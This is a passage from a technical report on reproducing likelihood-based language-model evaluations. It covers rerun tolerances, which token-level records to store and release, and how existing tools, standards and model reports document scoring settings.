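The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.3 to 1.7 nats, which is too narrow for four questions. Averaging the two wordings and using the t distribution, which allows for small samples, gives −0.25 to 2.25 nats. This interval includes zero, so four questions are too few to establish a gain.

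Ignoring clusters can matter on real tests too. Miller found that accounting for them tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports an estimate by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. The same paper handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's formulas to studies that compare more than two models.

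None of these standard errors is a suitable tolerance for a rerun, because a rerun on the same eight prompts has no sampling error. A mean gain of 0.7 would fail to reproduce the result even though it lies within one clustered standard error of 1.0. A rerun also needs the exact prompts, because rewording a question changed its gain by 0.2 nats in this example, several times the usual rounding error.

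### Setting a tolerance

The most direct way to find out how much a score varies is to measure the unchanged model repeatedly. Identical repetitions are of little use, because they often give exactly the same number. *CertiSum* (2026) tested ordinary deterministic BF16 on 32 questions. Repeated runs matched exactly, but 3 answers changed when the software processed four questions at a time, and 7 changed when it also divided the model among four GPUs. (The paper's own method kept every log-probability identical in all these conditions.)

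The repetitions should therefore differ in the ways that a faithful rerun might. *DiFR* (2025), which presents a method for checking that a provider runs the model it advertises, varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs the model was split across, and the software. A team with one machine can at least vary the batch size.

Suppose the bridge researchers score B on the untrained model in five such set-ups and get −8.42, −8.37, −8.45, −8.36 and −8.40. The standard deviation is 0.037 nats. B's gain is the difference between two scores, and comparing the original gain with a rerun's involves four. If the errors are independent and equally large after training, the difference between the two gains has a standard deviation of

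√4 × 0.037 = 0.07 nats

Twice that, or 0.15 nats, is a reasonable tolerance. The second team's gain of 2.0 agrees with the original 2.1. A gain of 1.6 would not, but the size of the gap could help identify the cause of the disagreement, since a token floor of −5.0 reduces B's gain to exactly 1.6.

The mean over all items needs its own tolerance. Rounding errors partly cancel in a mean, but a change of kernel could push many items in the same direction, so it is safer to calculate the mean in each set-up and report how much it varies. Comparing means is not enough, because they can agree even when results for individual items differ. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, studied models that refine a whole text in several passes. Changing the number format moved accuracy on three question-answering tests by about 0.3 points or less, even though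 answers to individual questions changed.

Researchers can check the whole procedure by treating two runs of the unchanged model as "before" and "after". The apparent gain should be close to zero, and a larger one points to a fault in the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test and sets in advance how small a difference counts as none. Setting this tolerance before the rerun prevents a team from widening it to fit the result.

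The tolerance also has to suit the measurement. Batzner and colleagues counted two scores as equal if they differed by no more than a billionth, which works when each answer is scored as right or wrong. Log-likelihoods from different GPUs would almost always fail that test, since Fuadi and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten of Jais's logits were identical on NVIDIA and AMD hardware.

For a hosted model, the researchers can score a few fixed strings many times on the day of the study and publish the average and spread for each. A later team would score the same strings before rerunning the study. If the new averages differ from the published ones by more than the spread would account for, the service has changed, and a different result for " ice" would not count against the original study.

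A tolerance statement for the bridge study could read: "We scored the untrained model in five set-ups that differed in GPU type and batch size, and the standard deviation of B's log-likelihood across them was 0.037 nats. With the same weights, prompts and scoring rule, a rerun should reproduce B's gain of 2.1 nats to within 0.15."

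## Which raw records let others recompute the result?

A reader of the bridge study needs the token log-probabilities to work out that a token floor of −5.0 shrinks B's gain from 2.1 nats to 1.6. The two totals, −8.4 and −6.3, are not enough, because three tokens at −2.8 each would also add up to −8.4, and the floor would not affect any of them.

### What each stored value allows

The table shows which calculations a reader can do without rerunning the model, depending on what the researchers stored for each answer in each condition.

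| Stored values | Log change, ratio and percentage points | Score per byte | New token floor | Check of tokens and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities, identifiers, boundary and text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token log-probabilities only | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Total log-likelihood and text | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Average per token, token count and text | Yes | Yes | No | No |
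| Average per token only | No | No | No | No |
| Token log-probabilities clipped at −5.0, and text | Only if no value hit the floor | Only if no value hit the floor | Only floors of −5.0 or higher | No |
| Whether the model chose the right answer | No | No | No | No |

A length-normalised score is ambiguous without the length. B's average after training is −2.1 per token, which could belong to a three-token answer with a probability of 0.18% or a one-token answer with a probability of 12%. Publishing the length lets readers recover the total, but multiplying by the length also multiplies any rounding error. B's score before training is −0.44 nats per byte to two decimal places, so its total over 19 bytes could be anywhere between about −8.3 and −8.5 nats.

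Token log-probabilities also give the probability that a reply begins with the answer's first few tokens. The log-probabilities of B's first two tokens add up to −5.5 after training, so 0.41% of replies begin with " a structural".

Others can't use stored numbers to score text that the researchers never ran, such as a synonym or the same answer after a neutral prompt. Researchers can also save the probability that the reply stops after the answer, which takes almost no extra computation. They only need to keep the answer's last token in the model's input, which adds one more row of log-probabilities, including one for the end-of-text token. For " ice", the end-of-text log-probabilities would be −1.5 before training and −2.6 after. Adding them to −3.0 and −2.0 gives the log-likelihood of the one-word reply, −4.5 before and −4.6 after.

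### A complete record

This is a full record for answer B, with invented identifiers and version names. A real record would include every decimal place the software returned.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Item and answer | bridge-001, answer B |
| Exact context | "The bridge was closed because of" |
| Exact continuation | " a structural fault" |
| Other text in the prompt | No chat template, system prompt or examples |
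| Context token identifiers | 112, 9041, 357, 6120, 1408, 285 |
| Continuation token identifiers | 261, 20733, 11892 |
| Boundary | After token 6 and byte 32 |
| Token log-probabilities before training | −2.0, −5.5, −0.9 |
| Token log-probabilities after training | −1.5, −4.0, −0.8 |
| Missing values | None before, none after |
| Kind of value | Natural logarithm, full vocabulary, temperature 1, no clipping |
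| Model before training | bridge-7b, revision 4c1e9a |
| Model after training | bridge-7b-tuned, revision b802d7 |
| Tokeniser | bridge-tokeniser, revision 19f3c0, for both models |
| Software | Inference library 2.3.1, scoring script revision 7d20b1 |
| Precision and hardware | BF16, with the log-softmax in FP32; one H100 GPU, batch size 8 |

Some of these records are deliberately redundant. A reader who converts the token identifiers back into text should get the exact context and continuation, and any difference points to a fault in the tokeniser or the script.

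If an interface had not returned the value for " structural" before training, the record should leave that position empty, flag it as "outside the top 20" and give the lowest value it did return, −5.2. Readers could then choose their own bound or substitute value.

The model, software and hardware are the same for every item, so researchers can record them once in a separate file. In Every Eval Ever, the shared format from Batzner and colleagues, one file describes the run and points to a companion file with a line for each item. The first file can also include the companion's row count and checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the companion. Contributors cannot edit a record once the project has accepted it. They add a corrected record and link the two, so others can still repeat earlier analyses of the original.

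### What existing tools save

The Language Model Evaluation Harness has a setting, log_samples, that saves all model outputs and test documents. It is on by default, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *entry points*, a page on the software's functions. For a multiple-choice question, the saved outputs include one log-likelihood per answer option.

These totals are enough for many reanalyses. In the lm-evaluation-harness source code, plain accuracy, both length-normalised accuracies and bits per byte all start from one total per option, as does a version of the Brier score that first converts the totals into shares of the listed options. Pointwise mutual information also needs the total for the answer without its question. But the totals don't show which tokens changed.

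Batzner and colleagues built converters that translate logs from the Harness, HELM and Inspect (the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software) into their own format. Their description of the converters shows roughly what each log contains. The table also includes OpenEval, a public archive of item-level results.

| Format | Log-probabilities | Token identifiers | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
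| Harness sample logs | One total per option | None listed | Prompt and options as separate strings |
| HELM run files | Per-item metrics and "token statistics" | None listed | Prompt and output in separate fields |
| Inspect logs | None listed | Token counts only | Messages and output in separate fields |
| Every Eval Ever, item-level file | No top-level field | Token counts only | Input and output in separate fields |
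| OpenEval | One value per response, plus a list of tokens | No separate field in the example | Input and response in separate fields |

The entries for HELM and Inspect are the least certain, because a list of the fields a converter uses may omit others in the log. What a tool saves can also depend on its settings. Inspect's logs are easy to check because UK AISI's reference page for them, *inspect_ai.log*, describes functions for reading them in two file formats. Researchers should score one item and open the log before a full run.

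Separate strings for the prompt and the answer show where the researcher put the boundary, but scoring doesn't always begin there. The Harness moves trailing spaces out of the context, so the logged text and the scored tokens could differ by a space, and readers need the token identifiers to tell where scoring began.

Every Eval Ever's item-level format has 17 top-level fields and doesn't allow extra ones. None of the 17 is for log-probabilities, token identifiers or a token boundary. A contributor could put log-probabilities in the free-form metadata field, but other people's software would not check for them there.

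Converting a Harness log can therefore lose a likelihood result. For multiple-choice questions, the converter takes the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer. In the bridge study, that option is " ice" both before and after training, so the two converted records would contain the same answer and the same score. The converter also copies the original run's metrics, but the gains of 1.0 and 2.1 nats would be missing unless that run had saved log-likelihood as one of them.

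The converter also scores an item as zero and marks it incorrect if the item's log contains no numerical score, so a missing measurement looks like a wrong answer.

OpenEval can store log-probabilities but does not appear to mark missing ones. The project's home page, *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation*, shows a reply from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to a list of questions, with a log-probability of 0.0 and an empty list of tokens. A log-probability of 0.0 would mean that the model was certain to write that exact reply, which is hardly possible for a long text, so the value is probably a placeholder. If the bridge researchers had been missing B's score from before training and had stored it as 0.0, B would appear to have lost 6.3 nats and become about 540 times less likely.

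These gaps would be easy to close. Under Every Eval Ever's rules, maintainers can approve new fields without the formal review that larger changes need, as long as the fields don't break existing records. An optional list of token log-probabilities and identifiers would qualify.

### The case for releasing records

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) asks researchers to publish every recorded result for each system on each test item, with information about the items. In one of its examples, a system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, which hid error rates of 34.5% for women with darker skin and 0.8% for men with lighter skin. The paper also cites a finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results, but that finding comes from a 2018 study and is weak evidence about current practice.

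Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, arguing that a standardised release should be the default wherever it is legal and ethical, because a test's average score hides many of its faults. Their best example is a set of simple deduction problems from the bAbI benchmark. A typical problem states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of.

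Jiang and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for groups of problems on which the same models tended to succeed or fail. The three clusters they found closely followed the correct answer. All 240 problems with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" problems made up the third. Success therefore seems to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name, not only on deduction.

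Likelihood studies can have the same problem. Training that made the word "wolf" more likely in every context would raise the log-likelihood of the correct answer on a third of these problems without improving the model's reasoning. The average gain would look like progress, but a reader with the item-level records could sort the gains by answer and find that they all came from problems whose answer is "wolf".

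Records also help explain failed reruns. Batzner and colleagues could trace the changed questions in HELM's Entity-Matching benchmark because HELM had published its items.

Reusing records is also cheaper than repeating evaluations. The same researchers estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their database would cost about $4,000 with a very cheap model and $370,000 with an expensive one. Both figures rely on rough assumptions, such as 1,000 short questions per test, and the higher one includes the cost of a second model to grade the answers, which likelihood scoring doesn't need.

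### Objections to release

The most common worry about publishing test items is that developers will train on them, deliberately or not. This would especially damage a likelihood study, because training on the correct answers directly raises the quantity the study measures. Jiang and colleagues reply that a standard public list of test items would help developers filter them out of training data and help outsiders investigate suspicious scores. That is true for developers who want clean training data, but a public list wouldn't stop the others. Publishing adds little risk when the questions are already public, as MMLU's are, and a leak can't affect earlier measurements.

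Licences and privacy can rule out publication altogether. Burnell and colleagues accept such exceptions but think most results can be released. They point out that psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing data despite harder privacy problems.

Harmful content makes the records of likelihood-based evaluations particularly difficult to publish. To measure the likelihood of a dangerous answer, a researcher has to supply the answer, so a complete record contains it even if the model would never have written it. Sampling replies to a dangerous question may produce only refusals, which are safe to publish.

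Log-probabilities can also reveal details of a private model. In most language models, the logits at each position come from multiplying a list of d internal values, h, by a fixed matrix W:

logits = W × h

A full row of log-probabilities is this product minus a constant, so all the rows lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions. Someone who collects more than d + 1 full rows can count how many are independent and work out d, a measure of the model's size. A record like the one above is much safer because it gives only one number per position. The objection doesn't apply to models with public weights.

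Storing only the scored tokens and their log-probabilities also takes little space. A test with 10,000 questions, four answers per question and ten tokens per answer has 400,000 scored tokens. At four bytes for each token identifier and four for each log-probability, that is 3.2 megabytes per condition, plus the text. Saving the full distribution over a 50,000-token vocabulary at each scored position would take 80 gigabytes.

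The remaining objections are that preparing records takes work and that, as Burnell and colleagues report, many researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up analyses first. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving each set of results an identifier that others can cite, and making release a condition of funding. Jiang and colleagues point out that the model's outputs already exist by the time anyone writes the paper, so most of the work is converting and checking files. Token log-probabilities, however, are available by then only if the researchers saved them during the run. The software computes them to get the total, but a script that keeps only the total discards them.

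### What each safeguard loses

Researchers who cannot publish a test's text can still publish the numbers computed from it, but not the token identifiers, since anyone with the tokeniser can turn those back into text. For answer B, the public record would contain six token log-probabilities and the answer's length, 3 tokens or 19 bytes. A reader can use these to compute every form of the change, apply any floor and divide by either length, but can't rerun the measurement, check the boundary or notice that the question was badly written. Burnell and colleagues similarly note that other researchers can add their own categories to released results only if they can obtain the test items.

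Publishing log-probabilities without the text does not keep the text fully private. If the model is public, an outsider can score a guessed answer and see whether the log-probabilities match. A match to several decimal places across a few tokens would be strong evidence that the guess is right. Rounding the published values makes guesses harder to confirm but limits the precision of any reanalysis.

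A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice different texts have different hashes. Publishing the hash of each item lets two teams check that they used the same text without revealing it. The hash can't be turned back into text, but an outsider can hash guesses until one matches, which is easy when the text is a name or a one-word answer. Adding a long secret string to the text before hashing prevents this, but then only people who know the secret can check whether their text matches.

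Every Eval Ever joins the question to the reference answer and hashes the result. Plain joining loses the boundary between them, since "because of" plus " ice" gives the same string as "because of " plus "ice". A study that made the trailing-space mistake would therefore have the same hash as one that didn't. Hashing the scored token identifiers together with the boundary position would give the two studies different hashes.

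With gated access, researchers can see the full records after they register and agree to conditions, such as not passing the data on. They can then run any reanalysis the full records support. But other readers have to trust these researchers, and whoever controls access could turn away a critic. Jiang and colleagues note that registration doesn't remove privacy or licence restrictions.

They also propose releasing items after a delay, such as one round of evaluations, or publishing some items and permanently holding back the rest. With a delay, outsiders cannot check a result while it is attracting the most attention. Holding items back helps detect leaks, since a model that does much better on the public items may have trained on them. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult. Readers can recompute results only for the public set. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge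 that nobody has yet established how well these arrangements work in practice.

A team with a private test could combine these safeguards. It could immediately publish the token log-probabilities and lengths for every item, publish the full records for a random tenth of the items, and let registered researchers see the rest. Any reader could then recompute the main result under another rule and use the public tenth to check whether the scored text and the boundary match the paper's description.

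## Do existing standards ask for these details, and do reports give them?

Researchers who want to publish these details can choose from three kinds of standard. Gu and colleagues want every team to run a test in the same way. Batzner and colleagues let teams run it as they like but ask them to record what they did in a shared format. Biderman and colleagues ask teams to share their exact code.

### One procedure for everyone

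Gu and colleagues proposed OLMES because published scores for the same model on the same test disagree. They collected results on ARC-Challenge from six sources. The table shows two of the models, with question marks where the settings were undocumented or differed between models.

| Source | Examples in prompt | Format | Normalisation | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | Characters | 53.1% | 59.4% |
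| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Cloze | Characters | 45.9% | 49.4% |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | Cloze? | ? | 43.2% | 48.8% |
| Falcon paper | 0 | Cloze | Characters? | 45.9% | 49.4% |
| OLMo paper | 0 | Cloze | PMI | 48.5% | Not given |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Choice | None | 53.7% | 67.6% |

The larger model's lead is 3.5 points in the Llama 2 paper and 13.9 points in the Llama 3 model card.

Even specialists can disagree about an undocumented setting. Gu and colleagues tentatively classify the Mistral 7B paper's scores as cloze. Biderman and colleagues believe the model's published ARC results came from the choice format, which they infer from a later report's scores for two larger models. The Mistral 7B paper reports 55.5%, which is much closer to the model's cloze score in Biderman and colleagues' own tests than to its choice score, so cloze is more likely.

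OLMES specifies every step from processing the data to scoring the output, with a reason for each choice. For example, prompts on seven of the ten tests begin with "Question:" and end with "Answer:". Teams that follow the standard can compare their scores without exchanging further details.

However, a fixed procedure doesn't cover new measurements. Gu and colleagues developed theirs for ten multiple-choice tests and for models without instruction tuning. They invite others to extend its principles to new tasks, but the bridge researchers would still have to choose a normalisation, which determines whether A or B scores higher before training. Procedures also go out of date. Biderman and colleagues examined a selection of well-known benchmarks and found that common practice now differs from the original paper's method for all except MMLU and MATH.

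### A shared format for whatever was done

Every Eval Ever has few required fields, and contributors can leave out what they don't know, so the database can include old results that a stricter standard would reject. When two records conflict, the maintainers keep both. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores from HELM and the Evaluation Harness. Both records are valid, and each identifies the software that produced the score and has a field for its version.

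A format like this preserves what people did, but it doesn't make their results comparable, and it can only hold details that somebody noted.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and presents a short summary format that lists each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. Its sample card for an OLMo 2 model gives a score of 56.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, under the metric "Multiple Choice-2". This metric divides the probability the model assigns to the true answers by the total it assigns to all the listed answers, and the card doesn't give that total.

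Their card for a Qwen3 model has "N.A" in place of the metric for 6 of its 11 capability results. Such gaps are easier to see in a standard form than in a long report.

According to Batzner and colleagues, several other proposals, including the 2025 framework Eval Factsheets, suggest metadata to report but not the low-level details of an evaluation. These proposals are alternatives to their own format, which also has gaps for likelihood results.

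### The exact code

Biderman and colleagues argue that publishing the full prompts is necessary but not sufficient, and that written descriptions omit choices that seemed too minor to mention. Code contains these choices even if nobody thought about them. In the bridge study, a reader of the code would find a token floor of −5.0 that the paper left out.

But code can't produce numbers without the model. If a company withdrew the hosted model that the bridge researchers had used, their script would still show how they calculated B's gain, but nobody could recalculate it without stored log-probabilities. Outsiders never had access to some other models, so the developers of the first Llama models had to copy scores for Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla from those models' reports.

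Code also depends on other software: in the HELM rerun, a new version of pandas changed the test questions. Reporting the exact code therefore includes listing library versions. For standard tests, Biderman and colleagues describe the easier practice, adopted by many users, of naming the task and the version of the Harness.

### Official guidance

Governments have begun to publish guidance too. In the notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices.

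In July, nine countries and the European Union built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The document advises evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs and to record the model's version and provider, the code version, and settings such as prompt templates and scoring configurations.

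Many likelihood studies fall outside its scope. It excludes evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and it is written for evaluators who use existing tests.

### Six items compared

The table checks five standards against six details that can change a likelihood result. The last row is the International Network's guidance.

| Standard | Scored event | Tokenisation | Baseline | Normalisation | Clipping | Raw records |
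|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMES | Fixed for ten tests | Fixes the space before labels | Neutral prompt on three tests | Fixed for each test | No floor in its formulas | Publishes prompts, examples and code |
| Every Eval Ever | Prompt, output and metric | Token counts | One model per record | Metric name and parameters | Free-form details only | Optional file of items |
| EvalCards | Benchmark, metric and prompting method | Not listed | Not listed | How outputs are scored and combined | Not listed | Optional link to code |
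| Exact code | Code and prompts | In the code | In the code | Settings for likelihood and perplexity | In the code | Model outputs, as a separate recommendation |
| Network guidance | Prompt template and scoring configuration | Not named | Human or AI scores for comparison | Metric and method of combining items | Not named | Full logs of inputs and outputs |

Clipping is the easiest item to leave out while following a standard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for "all relevant protocol settings", which could include a clipping floor. But a team that copied its scoring function from an earlier project may not know that the function has one.

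Raw records pose a different problem. A full log of inputs and outputs is enough to regrade written answers, but for the bridge study, such a log could contain the full text of all prompts and answers and still include no log-probabilities.

The standards are also mostly written for documenting one model's score on a test. A study of change has two conditions, so the researchers have to report the settings for both.

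### What the records contain

Batzner and colleagues measured how often contributors filled in each field of their database. The inference platform, the service that ran the model, is missing or marked unknown in 98% of rows. The database combines 31 source formats, some much larger than others. The figures below give the average share of rows with each field filled in, counting each format equally.

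| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum number of output tokens | 23% |

These figures probably make reporting look worse than it is. The platform field is meant for models reached through an online service, and contributors who run a model on their own machines use a different field. About 71% of the evaluation runs came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing preprints, and a paper may state its temperature in a paragraph that nobody copied into the database. Temperature and output length also matter less when the researcher scores a fixed answer.

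The metric identifier matters more for likelihood studies, but it is missing from nearly a quarter of rows on average. Even when it is present, it may be an ambiguous term such as "perplexity".

### An audit of 40 model reports

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined what developers disclose when they release open-weight models. The sample was 40 of the 64 eligible reports, drawn at random within each period. Two language models coded each report independently, and a third resolved differences between their codes.

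| Content of the report | Reports, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Number of training tokens | 29 |
| Some or all comparison scores copied from other reports | 22 |
| Amount of computation used in training | 12 |
| Comparison models rerun under one set-up | 8 |
| An evaluation by a third party | 8 |
| More than one training run | 4 |
| Training data described well enough to rebuild the mixture | 2 |
| Data mixture, token count and computation together | 1 |

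The audit did not cover likelihood settings, and most of these items concern training. Someone who has the weights doesn't need to know the training data to rescore an answer. The figure for copied scores is the most relevant, because copying can put a cloze score from one report beside a choice score from another.

Rerunning the other models solves this problem within a single report. Türkoğlu cites the Mistral 7B paper as a good example because Mistral's developers reran every comparison model with their own software, so readers can compare the models in its tables. But Gu and colleagues marked the paper's ARC-Challenge settings with question marks, so another team can't confidently add a model to those tables.

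No human has checked the coding, and the two language models often disagreed about whether the data mixture could be rebuilt. The audit also left out 80 model architectures whose documentation doesn't link to a paper. Those are the least documented, so these counts probably overstate disclosure across all open-weight models.

### A report that lists its own omissions

Bochkov (2026), in *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, tested whether a model can use a fixed 16-digit binary code for each input token instead of a learned list of numbers. The paper compares three new models and two existing ones using version 0.4.10 of the Harness, and reports that inputs were limited to 1,024 tokens, with no chat template or added beginning-of-text token.

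An appendix then lists what the summaries of these results omit:

- the exact task names and dataset revisions
- the number of examples in the prompt, except on MMLU
- any changes to the prompts for particular tasks
- the revisions of the models
- the number format and batch sizes
- how many inputs were cut short

Bochkov does not guess the missing details. The paper doesn't label a result "zero-shot" just because the summary gives no number of examples. Bochkov also says that an exact rerun would require the original commands, task configurations and raw results.

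The list can't replace the missing details, but it gives a second team somewhere to look if its numbers differ. The paper also reports more than one form of the same score, which makes a partial check possible. It gives perplexity per word and per byte on WikiText, and both come from the same total log-likelihood, so

bytes per word = ln(perplexity per word) / ln(perplexity per byte)

For the model with a learned input table, this ratio is ln 81.04 / ln 2.27 = 5.36. For the other four models, it is between 5.34 and 5.36, and rounding can explain the differences. All five were therefore probably scored on the same text, although the paper doesn't identify the version of WikiText.

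### Is fuller reporting worth the work?

Even supporters of fuller reporting worry about how much work it takes. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that releasing and documenting code can be a significant burden for small teams, and recommend shared software partly for that reason. Dhar and colleagues want reports to be easy to write and oppose requirements that would take too much computation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which items evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

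Some items take much more work to report than others. The bridge researchers could state the scored event, the token boundary, the baseline, the divisor and the floor in a few sentences, because they had to decide all five before computing a result. Saving the token log-probabilities takes a few lines of code and a few megabytes. Rerunning other developers' models or repeating the measurement on different hardware takes much more work.

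Disclosing these details can also hurt a team's reputation. Türkoğlu points out that a statement such as "we did not test this" needs no computation but makes a claim look weaker than silence would. A team that admits it never counted how many values its floor changed could look more careless than a team that never mentions having a floor. If journals required the same statement from everyone, the honest team would no longer be at a disadvantage.

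The evidence that reporting these details helps comes mostly from individual cases, such as the 15-point gap between LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores. Türkoğlu has no evidence that the audit's proposed rules would improve reports, and people could leave the added fields of a longer form blank, as has happened with the optional fields in Every Eval Ever. The case for reporting is strongest for details that nobody can recover later, such as a withdrawn model's token log-probabilities when the researchers saved only its average score. It is weaker for a divisor, which readers can sometimes work out from published scores, as with WikiText.
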